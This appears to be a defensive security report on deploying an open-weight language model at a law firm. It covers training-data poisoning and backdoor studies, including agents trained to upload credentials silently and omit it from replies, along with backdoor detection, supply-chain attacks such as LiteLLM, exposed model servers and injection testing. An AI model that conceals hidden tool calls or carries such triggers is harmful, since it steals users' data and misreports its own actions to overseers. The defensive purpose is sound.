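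The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million weights, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, but only 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on 260 billion. If an attacker had to poison 0.0035% of the data regardless of model size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. At the 0.1% assumed in earlier work, it would have required about 155,000.

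The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained a model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, so adding more clean data is a poor defence.

But gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and a law firm would notice it. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, which is no more alarming, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They did not test whether a backdoor from initial training survives the later training that makes the model a useful assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

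### What happened when researchers tried a more harmful behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack much closer to theft, a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They trained three models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then gave the models the usual later training, with no poisoned data, to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

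One version of the trigger was any folder name containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. After all the clean training, the largest model issued the harmful command on about half of its attempts at requests mentioning such a folder. Given 32 attempts at each request, it issued the command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ordinary ability.

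This kind of trigger is worrying because the victim supplies it. A law firm's folders contain many company names, and an attacker who wanted to harm one client could choose that client's name as the trigger. An odd string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to insert into the agent's input, was much less effective, at 10.5%.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents, however. Hu and colleagues tried 250 in five runs, and the finished agents never issued the command. Their documents were shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, at about 200 tokens each, so the fairest comparison is a run with 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more poisoned text than the earlier study's 250. In that run, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of requests containing the odd string. The 0.1% share that worked well is roughly 500,000 documents. An attacker could still generate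 that many web pages with a program, but it would take more work than posting 250.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) examined how much poisoned data is needed during fine-tuning to teach a model to make a harmful tool call. In 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. The number an attacker needs therefore seems to depend on the behaviour and the stage of training, and 250 is not a general threshold.

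Later training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers taught models to answer harmful requests after a trigger, and further training on clean examples of preferred answers stopped the behaviour. Hu and colleagues used the same collection of safety examples, but their backdoor barely changed. A likely reason is that these examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with the second, which involves running a command in a folder.

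Checking training examples one by one is unreliable too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor on its own but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The model learned from the clean examples which feature of the poisoned ones was the trigger. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were also hard to spot, because they stated the harmful rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine fix.

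Developers therefore need records as well as filters. ETSI requires them to document how they obtained public training data, and recommends recording at least each item's web address and the date and time of collection. If somebody later reports that a website was serving poisoned text in March, the developer can check whether the dataset includes pages collected from it that month. The law firm can ask for these records but may not get them, since many publishers of open-weight models release the weights but not the training data.

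### Model files that run code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that loading a model file can also run malware hidden inside it. This malware can harm the computer before anyone uses the model.

The best-known file format that can run an attacker's code is pickle, which Python programs use to save data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which can include calls to functions. Programmers use these calls to restore complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run a command on the machine, such as one that copies passwords. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, long saved models with pickle. Its newer versions block most such calls by default, but users can turn the protection off.

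Safer file formats contain no executable instructions. A safetensors file, for example, has a short header that lists the size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, so the program loading it only has to copy numbers into memory. A bug in that program could still create a security risk, but the format itself has no feature for running commands.

Staff can still accidentally undo most of the protection that safetensors provides. Some models come with their own Python code because standard software does not support their design, and loading tools will run that code if the user allows it.

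### What hashes and signatures prove

A file in a safe format can still be the wrong file. To check, staff can calculate the hash of their download and compare it with the one the developer published. If even one weight differs, the hashes will not match. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they give to others.

A hash is only as trustworthy as its source. An attacker who can replace the model on a download page can probably replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody holding the private key approved exactly this file. The firm still has to know that the public key belongs to the developer and trust that nobody has stolen the private key.

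Neither check shows that the model behaves well. In *SilentCall*, the attacker publishes the model and so could give the file a valid signature. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models on pairs of conversations about software tasks. In the poisoned copy of each pair, the date was in 2026 and the assistant made one extra tool call, which uploaded the user's credentials. The assistant's reply was the same in both copies and did not mention the upload.

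The resulting agents worked normally when the date was before 2026. From 2026 on, they uploaded the credentials on at least 99.6% of requests and never mentioned it in the main tests. The original model, shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the poisoned models had learned not to disclose it. The larger poisoned model matched the original's average score across 18 benchmarks.

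If one of these models had a valid signature, the law firm could identify who made it. After the theft, the firm would then know whom to blame and which other models to remove. But a signature does not help anyone decide whether to trust an unfamiliar publisher.

### What backdoor detection can find

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded work on trojans in AI models for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main approaches to detecting them. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion, arguably the more successful approach, searches for an input that would make the model misbehave.

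Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem for both. There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Removing a known backdoor without damaging the model is also unsolved, so a firm that finds one should discard the model rather than try to repair it.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and Microsoft's scanner uses this to narrow the search. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data. The scanner then tests whether suspicious phrases from those fragments dominate the model's internal processing and make its output unusually predictable, and ranks the likely triggers. It does not need to find the exact wording, because an approximate version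 of the trigger often works too.

Microsoft reports good results with few false alarms on models of up to 14 billion weights. The method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves, which suggests that the memorisation the scanner relies on is not always present.

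Their own method, which does not rely on memorisation, starts with a model they believe to be clean. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then compare the two models on other prompts. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the ordinary prompts did not reveal. In one test, where the trigger was an obsessive message about Harry Potter, even milder prompts about the books could stand out.

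This gives an investigator a topic to look into, although not necessarily the trigger itself. The method scored 0.91 on one backdoor and 0.40 on another whose trigger was a fixed string, where 1 is a perfect ranking of suspicious topics. Random guessing scored 0.31 and 0.17. The researchers manually added some topics close to the triggers. They argue that any large set of prompts would contain similar ones, but a firm that doesn't know what it is looking for might leave them out.

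Pallakonda and colleagues found two other ways a firm could defend against their attack. One is to run the model with more randomness, which sometimes makes it produce the harmful call without the trigger. The other is to monitor every tool call before it runs. A small classifier passes the most suspicious calls to a language model, which checks whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls were the same upload command, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different one.

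| Method | What the firm needs | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Phrases that produce a fixed response | Varied responses; poisoned examples the model did not memorise |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison | The weights and a clean model | Topics close to the trigger | Triggers unrelated to any topic tested |
| Running the model with more randomness | The weights and a way to recognise harmful calls | Calls that slip out without the trigger | Backdoors that stay quiet; harmful advice |
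| Checking tool calls as they happen | The tool calls | Calls that the user's request does not justify | Harmful advice; calls that look normal |

A clean result from any of these methods is useful because it rules out some of the cruder backdoors, but none of them comes close to certifying that a model is safe. They are weakest against the attack that might worry a law firm most, a backdoor that makes the model give slightly worse advice about one company. Such a backdoor produces no harmful tool call or fixed response to detect.

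### How attackers got into LiteLLM

Conventional software gives attackers an easier route, as the compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 showed. LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use many AI models through one interface. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* puts the package's downloads at around 97 million a month. The law firm's developers might well install it to compare the new model with their old one.

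The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. A group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM's maintainer, Berri AI, ran Trivy in the automated process that builds the LiteLLM package. VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* reports that Berri AI traced the break-in to that scan.

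The attackers were then able to publish under LiteLLM's real name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers get their packages. Accounts differ slightly on how. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says they used a stolen token, a kind of password that lets software publish a package automatically. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* refers to a compromised maintainer account.

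According to Integrity360's timeline, the attackers published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM with malicious code in it at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The second version was worse because, as OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hijacks LiteLLM's PyPI Package* explains, it included a type of file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. A developer who had installed the package could set off the malware by running an unrelated Python script.

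The malware looked for cloud passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings files where programmers often keep secrets. It also tried to spread to connected machines and to remain after the package was removed. The attackers had already registered a web domain resembling LiteLLM's to receive the collected data.

Researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first malicious release. They found it by luck, because a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until their computer crashed. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for days. PyPI blocked the project after the discovery.

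Comparitech's early estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials should be treated with caution. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) also records the theft but gives no total. Victims needed to do more than delete the package to recover. The security company Sonatype, quoted by Help Net Security, advised them to replace every password and key the malware could have reached, search for anything it had left behind, and in many cases rebuild the machine.

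Developers can guard against this kind of attack by listing the exact version and hash of every package they use and having the installer reject anything else. A firm that had listed an older version of LiteLLM would have been safe unless somebody updated the list that morning. Checking the package's origin would not have helped, because the package came from the real project's page. Waiting a few days before accepting new releases would have avoided the attack, but a firm needs to be able to skip the wait for urgent fixes, such as a patch for a serious flaw in its inference server.

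Berri AI's experience also shows why build tools should run with least privilege. A scanner has to read code, but it doesn't need access to a token for publishing it. If the scan runs separately, with no access to secrets, attackers who take over the scanner can still hide its warnings but cannot release software in the maintainer's name.

### Bringing an open-weight model into the law firm

The firm must first decide whose model to use. The small publisher's version would save work, but the firm would have to trust both that publisher and the company that trained the original. Under ETSI's rules, a system operator can use a poorly documented model only if the operator justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk, adds controls and shares the documentation with users. Unless the legal fine-tuning makes a big difference, the firm would do better to download the original developer's release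 and fine-tune it on its own blank templates.

Those templates need some protection too. The *SilentCall* results suggest that one altered template is unlikely to create a backdoor, but a supplier of a thousand templates could create one. The firm should record where each batch came from and who approved it, so that it can remove a bad batch and retrain from the original weights.

Staff should download the model to a development environment, a separate set of machines for building and testing. ETSI requires technical controls that isolate this environment and limit what people and programs in it can do. The machines should hold no client files or passwords for the firm's live systems, and should have no internet access except through a store of approved packages and models. Malware like that found in LiteLLM would then find little to steal and have difficulty sending it out.

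The staff accept the weights only in the safetensors format, refuse any code that comes with them, and check the file's hash and signature. They then copy the file to the firm's approved store and have the live servers check its hash whenever they load it. This last check detects whether a colleague or intruder has swapped the file, even months later.

The firm also needs an inventory, which ETSI requires to cover how components depend on one another. It should list the model, its hash and publisher, the fine-tuning data, the system prompt and every software package, including packages that other packages install. When another package is compromised as LiteLLM was, the firm can then find out within minutes whether it has the bad version and on which machines. Without the inventory, developers may not know they have LiteLLM, because another tool installed it.

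ETSI also requires the firm to evaluate a released model again before using it, whatever scores the publisher reports. General benchmarks would have missed *SilentCall*, so the firm should test the model on its own tasks, using invented client files. Staff could ask for the same lease reply hundreds of times, changing one detail each time, such as moving the date forward a year or two, inserting the name of a major client or opponent, or renaming a folder. They should compare the tool calls as well as the drafts, because a poisoned model may make calls that don't appear in its reply.

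These tests have a fair chance of exposing a trigger based on a date or company name, which would activate without further action by the attacker. They will almost certainly miss a trigger that is an arbitrary phrase. The attacker would have to get that phrase to the model, but because the assistant reads incoming email, a stranger could do this by emailing a lawyer.

The firm therefore has to assume a backdoor might get through. The restrictions it chose at the design stage work whether the harmful instruction comes from an email or from the weights. An assistant with no tool for sending data cannot upload a client's file, even if someone trained it to try. But a subtly bad draft would still reach the lawyer, who might blame the model's ability rather than suspect an attack. If several drafts for the same client go wrong, the firm should give the same requests to its old model and compare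 the answers, which it can do only if it has kept a working copy.

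## What protects a model once it is put into service?

The law firm now copies its open-weight model from the development machines to live servers, where the assistant can open real client files. The login, software and network around the model have to protect it, because it computes an answer to any text it receives, no matter who sent it.

### What each layer does

A lawyer must first log in to use the assistant. Without a login, the assistant cannot identify whose files to open, and anybody who can reach it can use it. Firms sometimes make the mistake of skipping the login for a tool that only people in the office can reach. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a model server on an employee's computer that required no password. A hostile webpage open in that employee's browser could have sent the server commands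 and planted lasting instructions in the model.

The application is the firm's own code. It looks up which matters the lawyer may open, assembles the model's input and checks each tool call. If those checks are missing, a trainee with a valid login can read a rival client's papers. The pages where staff configure the application need protection too. The security company Intruder found more than 90 chatbot systems open to the internet, in sectors including government and finance. An outsider could have rewritten the chatbots' workflows or exposed their users' data. Researchers also got into Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, through its application.

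The inference server should accept requests only from the application. If a lawyer's laptop can reach it directly, the lawyer can bypass every check the application makes. This is a risk even though the client files are stored elsewhere, because the server's memory holds the text of the requests it is handling, including other people's.

Behind the server are the stored weights, which an intruder could copy or replace if the firm left them unprotected.

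The application also needs credentials, such as tokens for searching files and saving drafts. It should attach these to tool calls itself and keep them out of the model's input, because a model cannot leak a token it has never received. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal credentials when organisations protect them poorly, share them between agents or never change them. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders who exploited LiteLLM gateways and harvested credentials. A gateway holds the keys for every model it connects to, so a single break-in can expose many keys.

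Automation tools are also valuable targets for attackers. One such tool, n8n, connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive and stores the credentials for them. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found 113,926 internet-facing servers running n8n. Among those whose software version Censys could read, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw.

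Finally, a firewall limits which outside addresses the servers can contact. Without that limit, an attacker who gets through any other layer can send the client's files anywhere. The six agencies recommend human approval for outgoing network connections where a mistake would do serious harm. Nobody could approve each connection by hand for 300 lawyers, so the firm should approve a short list of addresses in advance and block the rest.

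### Counts of servers left open

Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, includes an inference server. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, explains that a new installation accepts requests only from its own computer and requires no login. An administrator who changes one setting to give colleagues access can accidentally open the server to the whole internet. Docker, a common tool for packaging and running software, can also route traffic around a firewall that the administrator believes is blocking it.

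Several groups have counted exposed LLM servers. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, and then sent each server a simple test question. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used one day of the company's own scans and also sent prompts. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted every server seen over 293 days. In November 2026, the security company Rapid7 read the lists of installed models on open servers but sent no prompts.

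| Survey | What it counted | Open servers | Answered a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2025 | Ollama servers in Shodan's index, mainly on the usual port | 1,139 | 214 |
| Censys, September 2025 | Servers visible on one day, minus likely decoys | About 10,600 | About 1,500 |
| SentinelLABS | Every server seen in 293 days | 175,108 | No figure |
| Rapid7, November 2026, reported by Cornelißen | Servers found in one scan | 7,675 | Not tested |

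The largest count is more than 150 times the smallest, mostly because the surveys counted different things. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its servers only once. Censys halved its initial count of 21,100 servers by removing machines that ran more than 45 services and were probably decoys set up by security researchers. It also found over a quarter of Ollama servers on unusual ports (numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections), where a search like Cisco's would miss them.

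These figures therefore cannot show whether the problem is growing. Censys's count of servers exposing any AI-related software is a better guide. Hinton reports that it rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. Censys cautions that exposure alone does not prove a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in. The surveys also provide little evidence about law firms. More than half of the servers in the SentinelLABS study were on networks that include home internet providers, so many may belong to hobbyists.

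Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can list its models, use them at the owner's expense, copy them or add new ones. Servers that don't answer prompts are still at risk, because a stranger may be able to load a model onto them. In the SentinelLABS study, 48% of servers listed tool use as a capability of their models. If such a model can search company documents, a stranger could ask it for any passwords they contain. SentinelLABS inferred this danger from the servers' settings and did not test it.

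Rapid7 found signs that strangers had visited 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it studied, or 55%. Most of these held oddly named models, which appeared to be markers left by automated scans. On 55 servers, model names contained disguised paths to files such as password lists, although this does not prove that anyone read them. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, which suggests that nobody had checked the list of models in between.

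Attackers find open servers quickly. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, put 14 decoy model servers online and received the first malicious request within five hours. Over four weeks, requests came from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6% of those addresses asked a model to generate anything. Most of the requests were checks on what the servers offered. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same kind of probing in his own decoy's logs, where strangers kept asking the question in the title to find models they could use for free. Some attackers have since automated the work of exploiting the models they find. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports on an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

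If someone at the law firm opens a server to the internet, even for an afternoon, they should assume that a stranger will find it.

### A flaw in how Ollama reads model files

A login also protects against flaws nobody has discovered yet. In May 2026, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) disclosed a critical flaw that let a stranger read an Ollama server's memory without logging in.

Programmers call this type of flaw an out-of-bounds read. A model file lists the size and position of each block of numbers inside it. If a program doesn't check those sizes against the actual length of the file, a file can list a block as longer than it is, and the program will read past the end of the data into whatever is next in memory. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) places the fault in the code that loads GGUF files, a common format for models.

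*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the leaked memory could include system prompts, keys and other users' conversations. At the law firm, those conversations might include the lease a colleague was working on.

Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, released on 25 February, almost ten weeks before Cyera's announcement. A firm that installed updates routinely was therefore already protected against it when the news came out. Cyera estimated that 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet, but that is far more than the one-day scans found, and some would already have had the fix.

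An earlier flaw, Probllama, had a similar origin. Ollama accepted a file path supplied with a model without checking it properly. The developers fixed it in version 0.1.34. More flaws of this kind are likely because model files are complicated and a server has to interpret them before using them.

LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) notes that a login would not prevent such bugs but would stop random strangers from reaching them. It also warns that if a server runs with full administrator rights, any flaw that lets an attacker write a file can give them control of the whole machine. The firm should run its inference server with as few rights as possible and block requests to load or create models, which lawyers never need to make.

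### Copying a model by asking it questions

In indirect theft, an attacker saves a model's answers to many questions and trains their own model to give similar answers. If the questions cover contract drafting thoroughly, the copy may become good at it.

Cisco describes this attack as reconstructing the model's parameters, or weights. With a large language model, the attacker usually ends up with different weights that produce similar answers. The copy is likely to be worse on subjects the attacker did not ask about. It learns faster if the server also returns the probability the model assigned to each alternative word, so a developer worried about copying should withhold those probabilities.

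ETSI requires developers who offer a model to outside customers through an API to guard against attacks made through that API, and gives rate limits as an example. Suppose copying a model well enough to be useful takes 100,000 of its answers. With a limit of 200 requests a day per account, one account would need 500 days to collect them, by which time the model would probably be out of date, but 500 accounts could collect them in a day.

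The effectiveness of a rate limit depends on the checks on who opens an account. A developer can verify customers' identities, refuse bulk registrations, and look for groups of accounts that send unusually systematic questions. These checks make copying harder but not impossible. Lenhard describes a market that resells access to American models using stolen keys and bulk-registered accounts, and a patient copier's questions may look much like a legitimate customer's.

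None of this matters much to the law firm, because its model is open-weight, but rate limits are still worth having. A limit of 30 requests an hour would rarely inconvenience a lawyer, but it would hold a thief with a stolen password to 300 requests in a ten-hour night. It would also make it harder for one account to overload the server.

### Theft of the weights

An attacker needs access to the server, a backup or an administrator's account to steal the weights themselves, so a limit on queries does not stop this kind of theft.

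Limiting outgoing data can help protect a model's weights from theft because they are so large. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An intruder could send that out in about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the firewall holds the server to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes 13 days, which gives staff a reasonable chance to notice. The limit does not protect client files, because an intruder could still send out a whole lease in a fraction of a second.

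Encrypting the disk protects the weights if somebody steals the drive. But the server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who controls the running server can still copy them. Confidential computing tries to prevent this with protected hardware.

ETSI asks for "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential. The law firm fine-tuned a public model on blank templates, so it can put less effort into keeping the weights secret and more into preventing changes to them.

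### The security test before release

ETSI makes system operators responsible for testing before deployment, with support from developers, and recommends independent testers who understand AI systems. The law firm is both operator and developer, so without outside testers, the people who built the assistant would also be the ones testing it. They are likely to try only the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

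The testers should work on a copy of the live system filled with invented client files. They need an ordinary lawyer's account and a full description of the design, because a determined attacker may eventually learn how it works. Their test should include at least these attempts:

- Reach the inference server, the settings pages and the weights from an office laptop without logging in.
- Log in as a trainee and ask for a matter that the trainee may not open.
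- Email hostile instructions to a lawyer, rewrite them after every failure, and repeat each version many times, since a model can respond differently to the same text.
- Make each server contact an address that is not on the approved list.
- Find passwords or parts of the system prompt in drafts, logs and error messages.
- Overload the assistant, then see whether staff can restore it and work without it in the meantime.

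Passing a test is stronger evidence for some of these defenses than for others. If the firewall blocks a forbidden connection today, it should block the same connection tomorrow unless somebody changes the settings. A pass by the model doesn't provide the same assurance. Suppose the testers send 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. Statistically, the true success rate for emails like those could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming each attempt is independent, and cleverer emails could succeed more often.

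The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are even more pessimistic about testing. They note that the results of agent tests can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Models may also behave differently during a test, and a backdoor may stay hidden.

That is a good reason to keep the first release small, as the agencies also recommend. The firm could begin with ten property lawyers and a few low-value matters, then add more once it has seen how the assistant behaves in real work.

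### A deployment specification for the law firm

The specification below assumes that the firm runs the model and stores client files and logs on its own machines, and buys email and login services from outside providers.

| Layer | Required setting |
|---|---|
| Login | Require the lawyer's own account and a second check, even inside the office |
| Application | Open one matter per session, using the lawyer's own access rights; offer no tool for sending email; show drafts as plain text |
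| Inference server | Accept requests only from the application; run without administrator rights; turn off requests to load, create or copy models |
| Weights | Store them as read-only files; check their hash at every load; require two administrators to replace them |
| Credentials | Use separate tokens for searching files and saving drafts; end each token with the request; keep tokens out of the model's input |
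| Request limits | Allow each lawyer 30 requests an hour; let staff raise the limit for a deadline |
| Outgoing connections | Block everything except the two addresses listed below |

The assistant may contact only these outside addresses:

| Outside address | Who may contact it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's sign-in address at its login provider | The application | Confirm who is asking |
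| The firm's mailbox address at its email provider | The application | Read incoming messages and save drafts |

The inference server is not allowed to contact any outside address. It gets its model and software updates from the firm's approved store, and a separate machine with no access to client files downloads new versions for staff to check. The server also relies on machines inside the firm to get the time and look up network names. The internal name service should answer only for approved addresses, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the name being looked up.

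The email provider's address needs extra care because many providers use one address for all their customers. An attacker with an account at the same provider could receive stolen files there without the firewall detecting it. The firm should send this traffic through a relay that allows access only to the firm's own account, and only to read messages and save drafts.

The list also does not cover lawyers' own computers, which can connect to far more of the internet than the servers can. The specification requires plain-text drafts because an image in a draft could send client data out from a lawyer's computer without passing through the servers' firewall.

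## What must be watched, updated and finally deleted?

Once lawyers start using the assistant, the firm has to watch for problems that the tests before release missed. ETSI requires system operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents and fix flaws, but it only recommends that they analyse the logs. A firm that did only the minimum could therefore log a break-in without noticing it.

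### What the logs should record

An investigator can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by repeating the user's steps. This works badly with agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may act differently even when the prompts look identical, partly because models generate text with some randomness. The firm therefore needs a record of what the assistant did.

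| Record | What it should contain | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The account, device, time and wording | Whether a lawyer or a thief was asking |
| Retrieved documents | Each document's name, version and hash | Which clients' papers an intruder saw, and which letter misled the model |
| Tool calls | The tool, its inputs, and whether the software allowed the call | What the assistant did or tried to do |
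| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what the screen showed them | Whether a person saw the harmful part |
| Changes to instructions | The old and new text, and who proposed and approved the change | Which drafts the assistant wrote under bad instructions |
| Versions | The model's hash and the software version | Whether the trouble began with an update |

Each request should have a number that appears in all these records. If a reply concedes the wrong rent, staff can use that number to trace the draft back to the letter that supplied the figure. Without the record of retrieved documents, they might blame the model and leave the false letter in the file.

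An intruder will want to erase the evidence. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete records before it is carried out. At the law firm, ordinary code can send each record to a separate machine where entries can be added but not changed.

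Somebody also has to read the logs, using software to pick out the entries that deserve attention. Useful alerts flag an account that opens far more matters than usual, a run of refused tool calls, or a draft that cites no source. The agencies also suggest comparing what an agent reports doing with what it does. This would expose a poisoned model like those in *SilentCall*, which uploaded credentials without mentioning it in their replies.

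### How logs become a store of secrets

A complete log of the assistant's work would be one of the most sensitive collections of data the firm holds. The file store keeps clients' files separate, but the log would hold questions and answers from all 300 lawyers in one place. A thief who got into it would not need to search the client files, because the lawyers' questions would point to the important parts.

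The firm can reduce this danger by recording less text. If the file store keeps old versions, a letter's name, version and hash are enough to show what the assistant read, so the log does not need a copy. The wording of questions and drafts is harder to leave out, because an investigator may need it to recognise a prompt injection.

The firm can delete that text sooner than the rest. It might keep full questions and drafts for 60 days, and keep the times, accounts, document names and tool calls for a year. If it discovers a theft after four months, it can still tell clients which documents the thief opened, but not what the thief asked about them. Keeping the text longer would help that investigation but increase what the next thief could steal. ETSI sets no retention period, so the firm has to choose one and write down why. It also needs a way to suspend deletion when an investigation or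 court case requires the records.

Access to the logs should be more restricted than access to the client files. Monitoring staff can usually work from the times, names and counts. An investigator should need a stated reason and a second person's agreement to read the text, and the system should log that access too.

### Why a new model has to pass the old tests again

Suppose the developer of the firm's open-weight model releases a version that writes better letters. The old model ignored all 300 hostile emails in the security test, but the new one has different weights and may respond differently to any of those emails. If the developer trained it to follow instructions more closely, it may also follow hostile instructions more closely.

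A new model can also stop the software around it from working as intended. Staff may have adjusted the system prompt until the old model followed it, and the new one may respond differently to the same wording. The new model may have image input or another function that the old one lacked. It was also trained on new data, which could contain new poison.

For these reasons, ETSI recommends but does not require that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing. The standard does not define "major". The law firm could reasonably include new weights, further fine-tuning, a compressed copy of the same weights, a new tool and any substantial rewrite of the system prompt. It has little choice about newly downloaded weights, because the separate rule on re-evaluating released models is mandatory.

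The testers should repeat the old attacks, then write new ones for the new model. They should also run both models on the same invented files and compare their drafts and tool calls. A model update is less likely to change the results of tests on ordinary code, such as the software that limits which matters a trainee can open. The update is therefore less risky for a firm that relies on such code than for one that relies on the model's good behaviour.

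Firms that rent a model from a provider have less control over when it changes, because the provider can update the model without changing its name. ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and versioned APIs, which let a customer stay on one version while testing the next. It also requires operators to tell users before a model changes. A lawyer who knows about an update is more likely to report odd drafts afterwards.

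### How quickly attackers now use new flaws

Patches for ordinary software cannot wait for weeks of testing. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled over those eight months, to 10,740.

The researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws, rather than to a surge in flaws unknown to vendors. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a patched program to see what the vendor fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed the new one. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI for this work, but call this only a possible explanation for the emphasis on patched flaws. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Attackers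 were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

The clearest case of AI carrying out attacks involved PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reports that AI agents broke into 440 servers in 48 countries, some in under 30 seconds. According to Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article published by the investment firm a16z, one operator ran the campaign with a few hundred agents and a cheap open-weight model. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and breached the first victim less than four hours after starting.

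Even patching a flaw on the day it is disclosed can be too late. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw before its public patch, working from a rough idea of what it concerned. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit flaws in PHP, a language used by many websites, began four days before the October patches.

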